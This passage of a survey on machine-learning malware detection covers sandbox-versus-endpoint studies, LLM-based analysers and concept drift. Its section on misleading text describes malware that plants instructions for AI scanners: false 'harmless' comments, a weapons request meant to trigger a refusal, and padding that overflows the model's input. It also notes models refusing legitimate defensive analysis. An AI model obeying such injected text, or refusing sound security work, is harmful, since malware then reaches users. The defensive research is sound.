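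Trizna, Biggio and colleagues (2023), in *Nebula*, cleaned the report more carefully before training. They kept API calls with their arguments and results, file operations and paths, network ports and server names, and registry operations and keys. They replaced details that vary from run to run with placeholders. For example, a file hash became a marker for its type, and an internet address became a marker for "private" or "public".

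The next step, tokenising, splits the text into units called tokens. Trizna and colleagues tried both splitting at spaces and byte pair encoding, which builds tokens from character sequences that often occur together. The training reports contained nearly 8 million different tokens without the filters and about 2.5 million with them. Nebula keeps the 50,000 most common and replaces all others with a single "unknown" token.

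The cleaning greatly reduced the drop in performance on later reports. Trizna and colleagues trained on emulator reports from January 2022 and tested on reports from that April. F1 fell from 0.99 on held-out January reports to 0.75 on the April ones without filters, but only from 0.98 to 0.91 with them. The unfiltered model had apparently memorised details of particular runs.

Nebula then cuts each report to its first 512 tokens and pads shorter ones to that length. The network converts each token to an embedding and adds a code for its position, because attention by itself ignores order. Two transformer layers then process the sequence. Comparing every token with every other would take 512² = 262,144 comparisons, so Nebula divides the sequence into eight blocks of 64 and compares tokens only within each block. This takes 8 × 64² = 32,768 comparisons, an eighth as many. A small feed-forward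 network then produces the score.

Nebula reads only the first 512 tokens of a report, so it cannot detect malicious actions that come later in the run. Trizna and colleagues chose this length because it gave the highest F1, but they trained every version for the same few minutes. Versions with longer inputs need more computation and might have done better with more training time. Saul and colleagues criticise earlier behavioural networks for cutting reports short in this way.

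At a false positive rate of 0.1%, Nebula detected 57% of the malware in the April test, compared with 42.5% for Neurlux. On a different dataset that contained only API calls, a simple convolutional network that used only the call names detected 90%, compared with 85% for Neurlux and 83% for Nebula. The best design evidently depends on what the reports contain.

It is also unclear how much of what Nebula learns is about behaviour. Trizna and colleagues calculated which tokens most influenced its output. Some were plausible signs of malware, such as the name of a Windows library that programs use to obtain higher privileges. But eight of the ten tokens that pointed most strongly to a harmless program were hexadecimal numbers, many of which look like memory addresses. These numbers may depend more on the emulator than on the programs.

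### The test on real computers

The tests described so far all used reports from sandboxes or emulators. A deployed detector often has to classify a program from its behaviour on an endpoint (a user's real computer), because sending every program to a sandbox first would take too long.

Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, were the first to measure how well such detectors work on endpoints. They used about a million traces that an antivirus company had recorded on customers' Windows computers in over 100 countries between January and July 2018. The traces came from some 26,000 programs, about 900 of them malicious. The company's earlier checks could not classify any of these programs, so its software let them run normally and recorded their actions.

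Kaya and colleagues collected traces of around 150,000 programs from two commercial sandboxes, Tencent's and VirusTotal's. They converted the traces to a common format that covered files, registry keys, processes and mutexes. They trained on programs first seen before April 2018 and tested on later ones.

Kaya and colleagues tested three published approaches. The first, based on MalDy, counts pairs of neighbouring tokens and feeds the counts into a neural network. The other two follow Neurlux and Nebula. Many programs had several endpoint traces, so they picked one at random from each program's first day and averaged the results over 100 repetitions. The table shows the detection rates at a false positive rate of 1%.

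| Training traces | Test traces | MalDy type | Neurlux type | Nebula type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent sandbox | Tencent sandbox | 95.0% | 94.2% | 93.2% |
| Tencent sandbox | VirusTotal sandbox | 70.4% | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Tencent sandbox | Endpoints | 16.7% | 10.2% | 8.3% |
| VirusTotal sandbox | Endpoints | 17.3% | 10.9% | 13.1% |
| Endpoints | Endpoints | 49.5% | 43.5% | 42.8% |

Detection fell from about 95% in the sandbox to about 17% on endpoints, and training on endpoint traces raised it to only 49%. The oldest and simplest approach did best on endpoints.

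Even these figures are somewhat too high. Kaya and colleagues had too little endpoint malware to set some aside for choosing among models, so they averaged the 20 models that did best on the test set itself, which a developer without endpoint data could not do. When they instead chose the MalDy-type models by their scores on the Tencent sandbox, where they had trained them, endpoint detection was 11.2%.

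Models trained on endpoint traces also perform poorly on sandbox traces, so endpoint traces are not simply harder versions of sandbox traces. On a public leaderboard, Kaya and colleagues report that their best endpoint-trained model detected 10.0% of the malware in the Tencent traces and 19.6% in the VirusTotal ones.

### Why the sandbox scores did not carry over

One cause is that, in a layered product, a behavioural detector receives mainly the programs that signatures and static models could not classify. Kaya and colleagues simulated this by adjusting the mix of malware families in the sandbox test to match the endpoint test. Detection by a sandbox-trained model fell from 93% to 63%, even though the test still used sandbox traces.

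Malware that antivirus engines could not assign to any family was particularly hard to detect. It made up 24% of the endpoint malware but 5% of the sandbox malware, and the same model detected only 38% of it in the sandbox. Researchers also often discard files on which the engines disagree. When Kaya and colleagues left out files flagged by one to 19 engines, which made up more than a quarter of the endpoint test set, the endpoint-trained model's detection rate rose from 49.5% to 66.9%.

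The harmless files were also hard to classify. Nearly 8% of those in the endpoint test set came from Microsoft, almost all of them updates for its antivirus program, Windows Defender. They make sensitive changes to the system, as malware does, and the endpoint-trained model scored them about two and a half times as high as the average harmless trace. The sandbox test set contained only two such files.

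The remaining drop, from 63% to 17%, seems to come mostly from differences between the environments. Kaya and colleagues compressed traces together to measure how much they differ, on a scale from near 0 for almost identical traces to near 1 for traces with little in common. Traces of programs from Opera, the browser company, differed by an average of 0.05 within the Tencent sandbox but 0.69 between endpoints. For the WannaCry ransomware, the figures were 0.16 and 0.44. Training on sandbox traces therefore exposes a model to little of the variety found on endpoints.

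Part of this variety comes from users. On endpoints, the launcher for the game platform Roblox either downloaded a long list of files or started a game, depending on what the user clicked. In one sandbox it downloaded a similar list, and in the other it created a log file and stopped, probably because it had no internet access. Neither sandbox recorded it starting a game.

The traces recorded in a sandbox also reflect how the sandbox was set up. In the Tencent data, the Chinese browser Sogou Explorer appeared in 9% of the programs' traces, and all of those programs were malicious. The sandbox's operators had probably installed the browser to make the machine look realistic, and malware that attaches itself to other programs then infected it. On endpoints, the browser appeared in 0.2% of cases, none of them malicious. Kaya and colleagues found over 100 such false clues, including Spotify in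 the VirusTotal sandbox.

Malware that detects a sandbox tends to stop early and leave a very short trace, which creates another false clue. In the sandbox data, very short traces were much more likely to come from malware, and the model learned to give them high scores. On endpoints, short traces were no more likely than others to be malicious. About a fifth of endpoint traces had fewer than ten actions, and the model's detection rate on these was 15%, compared with 20% overall.

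Kaya and colleagues identified nine malware families as probably evasive, because their traces were shorter in the sandbox than on endpoints, and compared them with 21 other families. In the sandbox, the sandbox-trained model detected 89.8% of the probably evasive malware and 83.0% of the rest. On endpoints, it detected 20.4% and 23.3%, but this small difference could be due to chance because the comparison included only 49 probably evasive programs. The results on short traces are better evidence of the bias.

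Noisy labels add to the problem. Kaya and colleagues counted a program as malicious if more than five VirusTotal engines flagged it. By this rule, six of the 19 Roblox programs in the endpoint training data were malware, but none of the 29 in the test data were. The endpoint-trained model gave the test programs' traces an average score of 40%, probably because it had learned to associate Roblox with malware. Labels that changed over time were probably a minor cause, though, because the labels used for training agreed with more recent ones for at least 97% of all the programs.

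### Soft labels and invariant learning

Kaya and colleagues tried to correct for each of these causes. To deal with uncertain labels, they replaced the usual 0 or 1 with a soft label that depends on the number of engines $d$ that flag the program:

$$y = \min\left(\left(\frac{d}{20}\right)^{0.75},\ 1\right)$$

A program flagged by five engines gets a label of about 0.35, one flagged by ten gets 0.59, and one flagged by 20 or more gets 1, so training no longer pushes the model towards full confidence on disputed files. With endpoint training, these labels raised detection from 43.5% to 49.2% for the Neurlux-type model but only from 49.5% to 50.6% for the MalDy type. The Neurlux type is more complex and presumably fits wrong labels more closely.

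Changing the mix of malware families in the sandbox training data to match the endpoint training data raised detection from 16.7% to 20.0%. Giving every family equal weight instead lowered detection slightly. There were more than 600 families, many with few members or unreliable names.

Invariant learning addresses the differences between environments. It trains the model to represent two traces of the same program in nearly the same way, which discourages it from relying on clues found in only one environment. The model first turns each trace into a vector, and training then minimises

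$$L = L_{\text{class}} - \frac{\alpha}{|D|}\sum_{(x,x')\in D}\cos\big(\mathbf{z}(x),\mathbf{z}(x')\big)$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification error, and $D$ is a set of pairs of traces, where both traces in a pair come from the same program. The cosine is 1 if the vectors $\mathbf{z}(x)$ and $\mathbf{z}(x')$ point in the same direction, so similar vectors lower the total. The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of the cosine term. If it is too large, the model can reduce the total by giving all programs almost the same vector, which makes them hard to classify.

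With about 15,000 programs that had run in both sandboxes, invariant learning raised endpoint detection from 20.0% to 21.6%. With pairs of endpoint traces, it raised the endpoint-trained model's detection rate from 50.6% to 51.8%. Both results were still far below the sandbox scores. In the endpoint-trained model, scores for different traces of the same harmless program became much more consistent, but scores for malware varied as much as before. Malware may behave too differently from one computer to another for this method to work well.

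### How far the result applies

All the malicious programs in the endpoint data had already got past one company's other defences, so the 17% detection rate does not mean that antivirus products miss 83% of all malware. If earlier layers caught 95% of all malware, a final layer with a 17% detection rate would raise the total to about 96%, and one with a 49% rate would raise it to about 97.5%. Another company's defences would let through a different set of files.

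The data also cover only about six months of 2018 and contain no network activity. The endpoint training set had only about 500 malicious programs, compared with more than 46,000 in the Tencent set. In a separate experiment, Kaya and colleagues used a quarter, half and all of the endpoint data, and detection rose from 35% to 41% and then 46%. They doubt that more data would close the gap, but a company with a much larger collection could probably do better than 49%. However, their detectors used complete traces, which are available only once the program has finished, and a detector that has to stop malware before it does damage would have less information.

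No later study seems to have repeated the comparison on real users' computers. Kaya and colleagues offer to test other researchers' detectors on their endpoint traces, but the leaderboard lists only their own entries, dated March 2025. Newer research relies largely on controlled environments. *What Malware Actually Does* (2026) trains and tests its classifier on sandbox data. *Whetstones* (2026) describes a behavioural defence that detected all three attacks in a test on seven virtual machines, with false positive rates of at most 0.66%. Scripts simulated user activity, and the paper acknowledges that real users behave in more varied ways.

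## Language models as malware analysts

Developers train the detectors described so far on labelled programs or traces. A large language model has already learned from vast amounts of text and code before it is used on malware, and it can explain its verdict in words. Researchers use these models in three main ways. The model can judge source code or a report of a program's behaviour directly, write detection rules that researchers then test on labelled files, or work as an agent that runs tools such as a decompiler and uses the results to decide what to examine next.

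### Direct verdicts on sandbox reports

Saul and colleagues tried the first two uses in Trident. They obtained VirusTotal sandbox reports for 50,090 malicious and 40,803 harmless programs from BODMAS, a public collection of Windows programs from 2020 and earlier. They removed the sandboxes' own verdicts and anything from static analysis, but did not otherwise shorten the reports.

In the first test, Google's Gemini 3 Pro classified 1,000 of these reports, half of them from malware, as malicious or harmless. It caught 96.2% of the malware but also flagged 8.8% of the harmless programs. If one program in a thousand were malicious, only about 1% of the programs it flagged would be malware.

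One false alarm helps explain the high rate. Gemini flagged a harmless program with a valid digital signature, partly because the program changed the computer's internet proxy settings. Saul and colleagues had Gemini write a rule to detect this behaviour and ran it on 7,006 other harmless programs. The rule matched 158 (2.3%). Gemini was right that the behaviour is unusual, but a single report doesn't show how often harmless software does the same thing.

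### Rules that the model writes and researchers test

Unlike a one-off verdict, a rule can be tested on thousands of harmless programs before anyone relies on it. Saul and colleagues therefore asked Gemini to identify the suspicious behaviours in each of 4,307 malware reports from the first month of data and write a rule for each behaviour, which produced 13,998 rules. They kept the 8,648 that ran reliably, matched the malware they came from and matched none of the 7,006 harmless programs from the same month.

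Many of these rules described the same behaviour, because Gemini had generated them separately for each piece of malware. Saul and colleagues grouped the rules by name similarity into 2,396 clusters, most of which contained a single rule. The number of clusters a program matches serves as a measure of confidence. A program that matches none counts as harmless, and one that matches more than six counts as malicious. If a program matches one to six clusters, Gemini classifies it using the report.

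The filter does not remove all false alarms. A rule that matches one harmless program in 10,000 has about an even chance of passing a test on 7,006 of them, and the false alarms from thousands of rules add up. When Saul and colleagues treated every program that matched a rule as malicious, they flagged 1.6% of harmless programs in later months. Leaving the uncertain cases to Gemini reduced this to 0.24%.

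### Trident's majority vote

Trident takes a majority vote among gradient-boosted trees trained on EMBER's static features, the rules, and Gemini's direct reading of the report. If the rules give no clear verdict and the other two disagree, Trident flags the program as malware only if the trees' score passes a threshold, which is higher if Gemini labels the program harmless. Only 1.2% of decisions needed this tie-break. To save money, Trident uses Gemini only if the trees and the rules disagree.

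The table shows average results over the months after training. The last column gives the precision calculated for a population in which one program in a thousand is malicious.

| Detector | Detection rate | False positive rate | F1 | Alarms that are right, 1 in 1,000 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 94.2% | 1.60% | 0.964 | 6% |
| Rules, with Gemini for uncertain cases | 93.6% | 0.24% | 0.966 | 28% |
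| Trees on static features | 93.6% | 0.10% | 0.966 | 48% |
| The same trees, retrained every month | 95.8% | 0.08% | 0.978 | 55% |
| Trident | 96.4% | 0.03% | 0.982 | 76% |

The vote works because the components fail on different files. The rules mostly missed malware with very short reports, because it had crashed or had probably detected the sandbox. Neither problem affects static analysis. The trees did worse on malware families absent from their training data, and these became more common as the months passed. A new family often shares some behaviour with older ones, so the rules could still match it. Over the year, the trees' F1 fell from 0.975 to 0.91, while Trident's was about 0.975 at both the start and the end.

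Trident achieved this without new labels, whereas the retrained trees needed experts to label 1% of each month's files. But every program must first run in a sandbox, which can take five minutes or more, so Saul and colleagues expect a real product to classify the easy files by other means.

### Whether the model had seen the malware before

Gemini 3's training data extend to January 2025, more than four years after the newest BODMAS samples, so the model may have learned from published analyses of the same malware. Saul and colleagues acknowledge this and note that no model with sufficient reasoning ability predates the dataset.

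Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has the same training cut-off, wrote rules from reports on 4,307 malicious programs first seen in 2026. The rules that passed the filter detected 93.9% of another 589 malicious programs first seen that year. The detection rate on BODMAS was similar, at 94.2%, so memorised samples probably do not explain it.

The check covers only part of Trident, though. Saul and colleagues could not obtain new harmless programs, so they filtered the 2026 rules on the old ones and could not measure a false positive rate. They also did not repeat the direct verdicts or the majority vote. The malware used to write and test the rules came from the same period, so the result does not show whether rules written in 2026 would still work a year later.

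### Malicious packages on npm and PyPI

Language models are well suited to analysing source code because it is text. Most research on using them this way concerns npm and PyPI, the public collections from which JavaScript and Python developers install ready-made packages. Attackers publish malicious packages there under misleading names or take over the accounts of developers whose packages people already trust.

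*How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 detection tools on 6,420 malicious npm packages and 7,288 popular harmless ones. Two of the tools, SocketAI and IntelGuard, used the same language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, but SocketAI detected 44.4% of the malware and IntelGuard 93.8%. Their false positive rates, calculated from the published precision, were about 0.7% and 1.5%.

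SocketAI prompts the model to make a first assessment, then to challenge that assessment, and finally to write a combined report. Guo and colleagues, who rebuilt the tool from its published description, found that the second step often led the model to drop correct detections. SocketAI also analyses only the first 20 files of a package. IntelGuard instead retrieves similar cases from a knowledge base built from over 8,000 reports on past attacks and has the model compare the new code with them.

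Guo and colleagues attribute the whole gap to how each tool structures the evidence. This may overstate the effect of structure, because the test packages were publicly reported malware. If IntelGuard's knowledge base covers some of the same attacks, the tool was partly matching known cases, which would not help it detect a new kind of attack. GuardDog, a rule-based tool without a language model, performed nearly as well as IntelGuard. It detected 89.9% of the malware at a false positive rate of about 2.5%, and took 2.6 seconds per package, compared with 146 seconds for SocketAI.

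Newer models seem to need less elaborate procedures. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 4,884 npm files from January 2025 to July 2026, half of them malicious. With a short prompt and no examples, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna missed 7.3% of the malicious files and flagged at most one of the 2,442 harmless ones. With the same model, a three-stage procedure based on SocketAI missed 9.5% and cost $101, compared with $9 for the short prompt.

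The result is impressive, but the test was easier than screening a whole package, because each malicious example was the file that contained the harmful code. The test also used only 2,442 harmless files, too few to rule out a false positive rate of 0.1%, which would matter for a registry where nearly all packages are harmless.

Large files were a much bigger problem because models can process only a limited amount of text at once. Attackers exploit this limit by hiding harmful code in very long files. In June 2026, attackers compromised an npm package with over 100,000 weekly downloads and stored their code as a list of 1.3 million numbers. In the short-prompt test, about 30% of the 512 test files longer than 25,000 tokens did not fit into the models' input. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues counted these files as harmless, since nobody could review them all by hand.

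Their program, CASHEWS, shortens such files before passing them to the model. It decodes disguised text, separates bundled components, removes code that does not seem to affect any sensitive operation, and abbreviates long names and values. If the file is still too large, CASHEWS passes on only the three components with the most sensitive operations. The table gives results for the short prompt.

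| Model | Malware missed, all files | Malware missed, large files | Malware missed, large files with CASHEWS | False positives, large files with CASHEWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 7.2% | 36.7% | 21.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.3% | 34.9% | 19.3% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 11.5% | 34.3% | 15.7% | 0.9% |

CASHEWS is less suitable for ordinary files. On the full set, it raised Luna's miss rate from 7.3% to 8.0%, presumably because it sometimes removes a useful clue.

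As with Trident, the models may have encountered some of this malware in training. *MalTotal* (2026) describes another detector based on language models and reports a test on 260 malicious packages released after those models. Precision and recall were slightly higher on older packages, which could be because the models had seen some of them in training, but the detector still did well on the new ones.

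Results on PyPI vary much more, mainly because many of the models tested were small. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models under different prompts and settings. Average F1 ranged from 0.40 for a small open model to 0.99 for GPT-4.1. The models rarely missed much malware, but in 51% of the configurations more than half of the alarms were false. These figures come from only 103 files, ten of them malicious, so small differences between models mean little.

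Adding a few worked examples to a plain request lowered the average F1 from 0.74 to 0.23, barely above the 0.18 that a detector would get by flagging every file. GPT-4.1 still classified every file correctly with the examples. Examples helped IntelGuard, so the drop may come from the smaller models' difficulty with longer prompts, or from examples that did not resemble the file in question.

Ryan and colleagues also asked the models to identify the specific malicious behaviours in 370 packages that experts had labelled line by line. The models found 41% of the labelled behaviours, and 70% of the behaviours they named were present. They did best on recognisable code, such as a call that runs a system command, and poorly on clues that require outside information, such as whether a package's name imitates a popular one. A correct verdict can therefore come with an incomplete or partly wrong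 explanation, which weakens one of the main arguments for using language models.

Another option is to use a language model without asking it to decide whether code is malicious. *Preflight* (Jandali, Sheybani and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5.4 mini to write short test programs that call the functions an application uses from a Python package. A sandbox records what happens when the programs run, and fixed rules look for suspicious actions, where possible by comparison with an earlier version of the package. In the two attacks where Jandali and colleagues also tried only loading the package, the harmful behaviour appeared only when the test program called the right function.

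Preflight flagged none of 100 harmless packages, but with a sample of that size, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3%. It returned a malicious verdict for four of five applications that used packages from real attacks. The fifth application never reached the compromised part of its package and received a clean verdict, which holds only as long as the application does not change. One of the four detections is weak because it was based on three network contacts, two of which belonged to the sandbox itself. Under Preflight's rules, the one remaining contact would have made the package only "suspicious".

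### Agents that work with a decompiler

Most Windows malware comes as machine code, without the source code. A decompiler can reconstruct an approximation of the source, but the original function and variable names are usually gone, and a large program may contain thousands of functions. A language model cannot usefully process all of this at once, so researchers use it as an agent that chooses which parts of the program to examine.

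Microsoft's agent for this task is Project Ire. According to its web page, the agent starts with only the file. It determines the file's type and structure, then examines it function by function, using decompilers, sandboxes and other analysis tools. It links each claim to the code or behaviour that supports it, and a separate component checks the final report against this evidence.

Microsoft Research's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* reports a first test on Windows drivers, the programs that let Windows control devices. The Project Ire agent detected 83% of the malicious drivers and flagged 2% of the harmless ones. The malicious drivers came from a public list of drivers that attackers use, and the harmless ones came from Windows Update. The two groups may therefore have differed in ways unrelated to malice, such as publisher.

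A second, much harder test used nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's automated systems could not classify and that no expert had yet reviewed (Help Net Security, *Project Ire*). SiliconANGLE (2025) reports a detection rate of 26%, a false positive rate of 4% and a precision of 0.89. These figures imply that slightly more than half of the files were malicious. If only 1% had been malicious, about 6% of the alarms would have been correct at the same detection and false positive rates.

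Microsoft called this performance "moderate", which seems fair. An agent that finds a quarter of the malware with few false alarms could save analysts a lot of work on files that other systems have failed to classify, but it cannot show that the remaining files are harmless. Microsoft plans to include the agent in its Defender security products under the name Binary Analyzer. The project page still cites the driver test for accuracy and gives no detection rate for newer models.

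BinaryAudit, a public benchmark from the software company Quesma, tests agents on trojans in the older sense of harmful functions hidden inside legitimate programs. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) define a backdoor as hidden code that gives an attacker access to a computer. They added backdoors to open-source network software, such as a web server, and removed the names that would have made the compiled programs easier to read. The agents could use two free reverse-engineering tools, Ghidra and Radare2. In most tasks, an agent had to detect a backdoor and identify the function that contained it.

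Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best in the original test, finding 49% of the backdoors. Grabowski and colleagues describe these backdoors as fairly easy for a skilled human to spot. The tested models falsely reported a problem 28% of the time on clean programs. Grabowski and colleagues would expect a false positive rate below 0.001% for practical use.

In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 found a backdoor in a web server within five minutes. After a search for suspicious text found nothing, the agent listed the system functions that each component imports, identified one that runs commands, and traced it to code that executed instructions from an incoming web request. In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 missed a backdoor, although it reached the function containing it and found that the function ran a command. It treated this as a normal feature of the program and moved on without checking where the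 command came from. The command arrived from the network, so an attacker could choose it.

False alarms had other causes. Gemini 3 Pro reported that one server would execute text from a configuration option, but the server only reads that option as a number. In other cases, agents spent most of their effort on ordinary library code that looked unusual.

The current leaderboard, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, covers 26 models and 33 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% of the backdoors, with false alarms on 17% of the clean programs. GPT-5.2-Codex at its highest reasoning setting found 46% with no false alarms. This is a much better balance, but the benchmark has too few clean programs to show that the false-alarm rate is anywhere near 0.001%. The leaderboard probably understates what agents can do now, because it lacks the strongest models of late 2026, which are considerably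 more capable at software tasks. It also tests only free tools, and Grabowski and colleagues left out programs written in Go because those tools handled them badly, although a commercial decompiler handled them well.

### Text meant to mislead or stop the analyst

A language model receives its instructions and the file it examines as one stream of text. If the file contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and malware authors have begun to try it. The injected text usually sits in a comment, which has no effect when the program runs.

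*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) surveys 84 samples of this kind for Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group. The samples belong to four malware families and date from January 2025 to July 2026. The earliest family, FRUITSHELL, contains a comment that falsely calls the program harmless. Over the following 15 months, Talos found the same comment in nine unrelated scripts by at least four attackers.

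Copying a comment is very easy, but it doesn't work reliably. In Talos's tests, the most successful techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. The text also has to be readable for the model to respond to it, so a scanner can search for it. Text addressed to an AI analyst has little purpose in harmless software, and Talos uses it to find new samples.

Other attackers try to make the model stop its analysis. In September 2026, WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker* described a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 had used against a target in Ukraine. The security company ESET, which runs the site, found a comment in the script that asks for dangerous weapons information. Language models are trained to refuse such requests, and the attackers apparently hoped that a scanner would refuse to continue before it reached the malicious code. The script was designed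 to install a program that downloads more malware.

WeLiveSecurity also lists similar attempts in malicious packages. Some PyPI packages contained false instructions to the model, and one npm package contained a huge amount of repeated text, apparently to use up the model's input limit. The repeated text exploits the weakness that Noirot Ferrand and colleagues measured, in which a file that is too long passes as harmless.

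These cases show what attackers have tried, and they suggest that attackers expect to face AI scanners. There seems to be no public report of a commercial product missing an attack because of such text, though a company would have little incentive to disclose a miss. Talos's 35% figure comes from its own tests and is not a failure rate for products in use.

Fetterman recommends that analysis systems treat text inside a sample as evidence, never as an instruction. This is hard to guarantee within the model, because current models do not reliably separate the two, but the design of the surrounding system can limit the damage. In Trident, misleading text in a report could directly influence only Gemini's vote, since the static trees and the finished rules do not interpret instructions. In Preflight, fixed rules decide the verdict, although text in a package could still affect the test program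 that the model writes.

CASHEWS deletes comments and shortens long strings before passing the file to the model. This removes many injected instructions, but those instructions are a strong sign of malice, so a scanner should check for them first.

A model's refusal to analyse a file should never count as a clean verdict. In Saul and colleagues' test of 1,000 reports, Gemini returned a "prohibited content" error for three, all from malware. Treating these errors as detections would have raised the detection rate from 96.2% to 96.8% without adding a false alarm. Three cases are too few to justify blocking every refused file, but they support sending such files to another model or a human analyst. The same applies to files that are too long or that the model could read only in part.

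Models can also refuse legitimate work without any trick by an attacker, because malware analysis resembles the activities they are trained to avoid. Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that* argues that organisations should be able to choose the restrictions on the models they use for defence. Talos also compared 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings for security work and found no clear winner. More reasoning did not reliably improve the analysis, so security teams would have to test a model on their own files before relying on it.

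## Accuracy on new malware and over time

A deployed detector has to classify files that appeared after its training ended. Many published scores come from tests that don't impose this condition, and these scores are often much too high. Malware authors and ordinary developers both keep changing their programs. The resulting loss of accuracy, known as concept drift, is in addition to the gap between sandboxes and endpoints.

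### Why a random split flatters a detector

Researchers often mix files from several years, train on a random part and test on the rest. In ten-fold cross-validation, a common version of this, they divide the files into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, repeating this until they have tested on every part.

As in Saxe and Berlin's experiment, a random split puts close variants of the same malware in both the training set and the test set, whereas a detector in use also meets new families. A random split can also train a detector on apps from 2016 and test it on an app from 2014, although a real detector in 2014 could not have learned from later apps. Precision and F1 are inflated further if the test set has a higher share of malware than the detector would meet in use.

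*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured these effects on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. Estimates of the share of malware among Android apps ranged from 6% to 18.8%, and the study used 10%. It tested Drebin's linear model and MaMaDroid, which uses statistics on calls between Android functions. The table gives F1 for different ways of building the test. The training and test sets had the same share of malware.

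| Training and test apps | Malware | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 90% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Random split | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on later apps, tested on earlier ones | 10% | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The last row shows how much drift an unrealistically high share of malware can hide. If 90% of the apps are malicious, a detector that flags every app has a precision of 0.9 and a detection rate of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.95. Both detectors scored about 0.95. MaMaDroid's developers had reported an F1 of up to 0.99 when 86% of the apps were malware.

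### TESSERACT's rules and its score over time

Pendlebury and colleagues propose three rules for a realistic test. Every training file must be older than every test file. Within each test period, the malicious and harmless files must come from the same time. Otherwise, a model can learn to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by the version of Android they were written for. The share of malware in the test must be close to the share in real use, but developers may choose a different share for training.

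To summarise performance over time, they divide the test into periods, usually months, and calculate a score such as F1 for each. The area under time (AUT) is the area under the curve of these scores, scaled so that a perfect detector gets 1:

$$\text{AUT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{f_k + f_{k+1}}{2}$$

Here $f_k$ is the score in period $k$ and $N$ is the number of periods. Suppose a detector's F1 in four successive months is 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.55, so the AUT is 1.95/3 = 0.65. A detector with an F1 of 0.65 in every month would have the same AUT, so the monthly scores are still worth reporting.

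Over the 24 test months, Drebin had an AUT of 0.58 and MaMaDroid 0.32. A deep network using Drebin's features reached 0.64, although Drebin's linear model did better in the first few months. MaMaDroid would have ranked first by best published score. AUT is now more widely used, and *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a public Android benchmark that ranks detectors by AUT over four test rounds between 2020 and 2022.

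### EMBER2024 and the malware that scanners missed

The largest recent test of this kind is EMBER2024. Joyce and colleagues collected 3,238,315 files that first appeared on VirusTotal between 24 September 2023 and 14 December 2024. The files are in six formats: 32-bit, 64-bit and .NET programs for Windows, Android apps, Linux programs and PDF documents. Each of the 64 weeks has 50,500 files, half of them malicious. The first 52 weeks form the training set (2,626,000 files) and the last 12 form the test set (606,000 files).

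The other 6,315 files form a "challenge set" of malware that no engine on VirusTotal flagged at first. At least 30 days later, enough engines flagged these files for Joyce and colleagues to label them malicious.

EMBER2024 follows TESSERACT's rules on dates but not its rule that the share of malware be realistic. Alharbi and Syed (2026), in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, plan to repeat their tests on EMBER2024 with more realistic shares. These include a ratio of one malicious file to 55 harmless ones, which other researchers consider close to what companies' computers encounter. Joyce and colleagues removed near-duplicates, but only within each week, so a close variant of a training file can still appear in the test set.

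The baseline detector uses gradient-boosted trees with settings close to the defaults, not a neural network. Joyce and colleagues report a ROC AUC on the ordinary test files of 0.9969 in their main comparison and 0.9949 in another experiment, where the detector caught 94.48% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%. Both figures are for trees trained on the full training set with the same settings, and the paper does not explain the difference. If there were 55 harmless files for every malicious one, about 63% of the alarms would be correct at those detection and false positive rates, compared with 99% on the released test set.

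Joyce and colleagues then replaced the ordinary test malware with harder files and kept the same 303,000 harmless ones.

| Malware in the test | Malicious files | Share of malware | ROC AUC | Precision-recall AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test malware | 303,000 | 50% | 0.9969 | 0.9971 |
| Families absent from the training set | 2,709 | 0.9% | not given | 0.8992 |
| Challenge set | 6,315 | 2.0% | 0.9542 | 0.5722 |

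The ordinary test is a poor measure of how well the trees detect new families. The 2,709 files from new families, which cover 75 families with at least ten test files each, make up under 1% of the test malware, so the overall score would barely change if the trees missed them all. By contrast, 12 families account for 34% of the malware in the training and test sets. Joyce and colleagues conclude that their features resist drift over a few weeks, which seems right for new versions of known malware.

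A ROC AUC of 0.954 on the challenge set means that, on average, 4.6% of the harmless files score higher than a given piece of challenge malware. With 303,000 harmless files in the test, that is about 13,900 files, more than twice the number of malicious files in the whole test. An analyst who started with the highest scores would have to get through many false alarms to find most of the malware. Precision-recall AUC reflects the number of false alarms, while ROC AUC measures only the proportion of harmless files that score too high.

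Part of the fall in precision-recall AUC comes from the smaller share of malware, because guessing would score 0.5 on the ordinary test but only 0.02 on the challenge set. The challenge malware is also clearly harder to detect, because ROC AUC, which does not depend on the share of malware, fell too. The proportion of pairs of malicious and benign files ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.3% to 4.6%. The test on new families had an even smaller share of malware but a much higher precision-recall AUC, so files that had evaded every engine were harder to detect than files from new families. Age does not explain this, since the challenge files come from all 64 weeks, including the training period.

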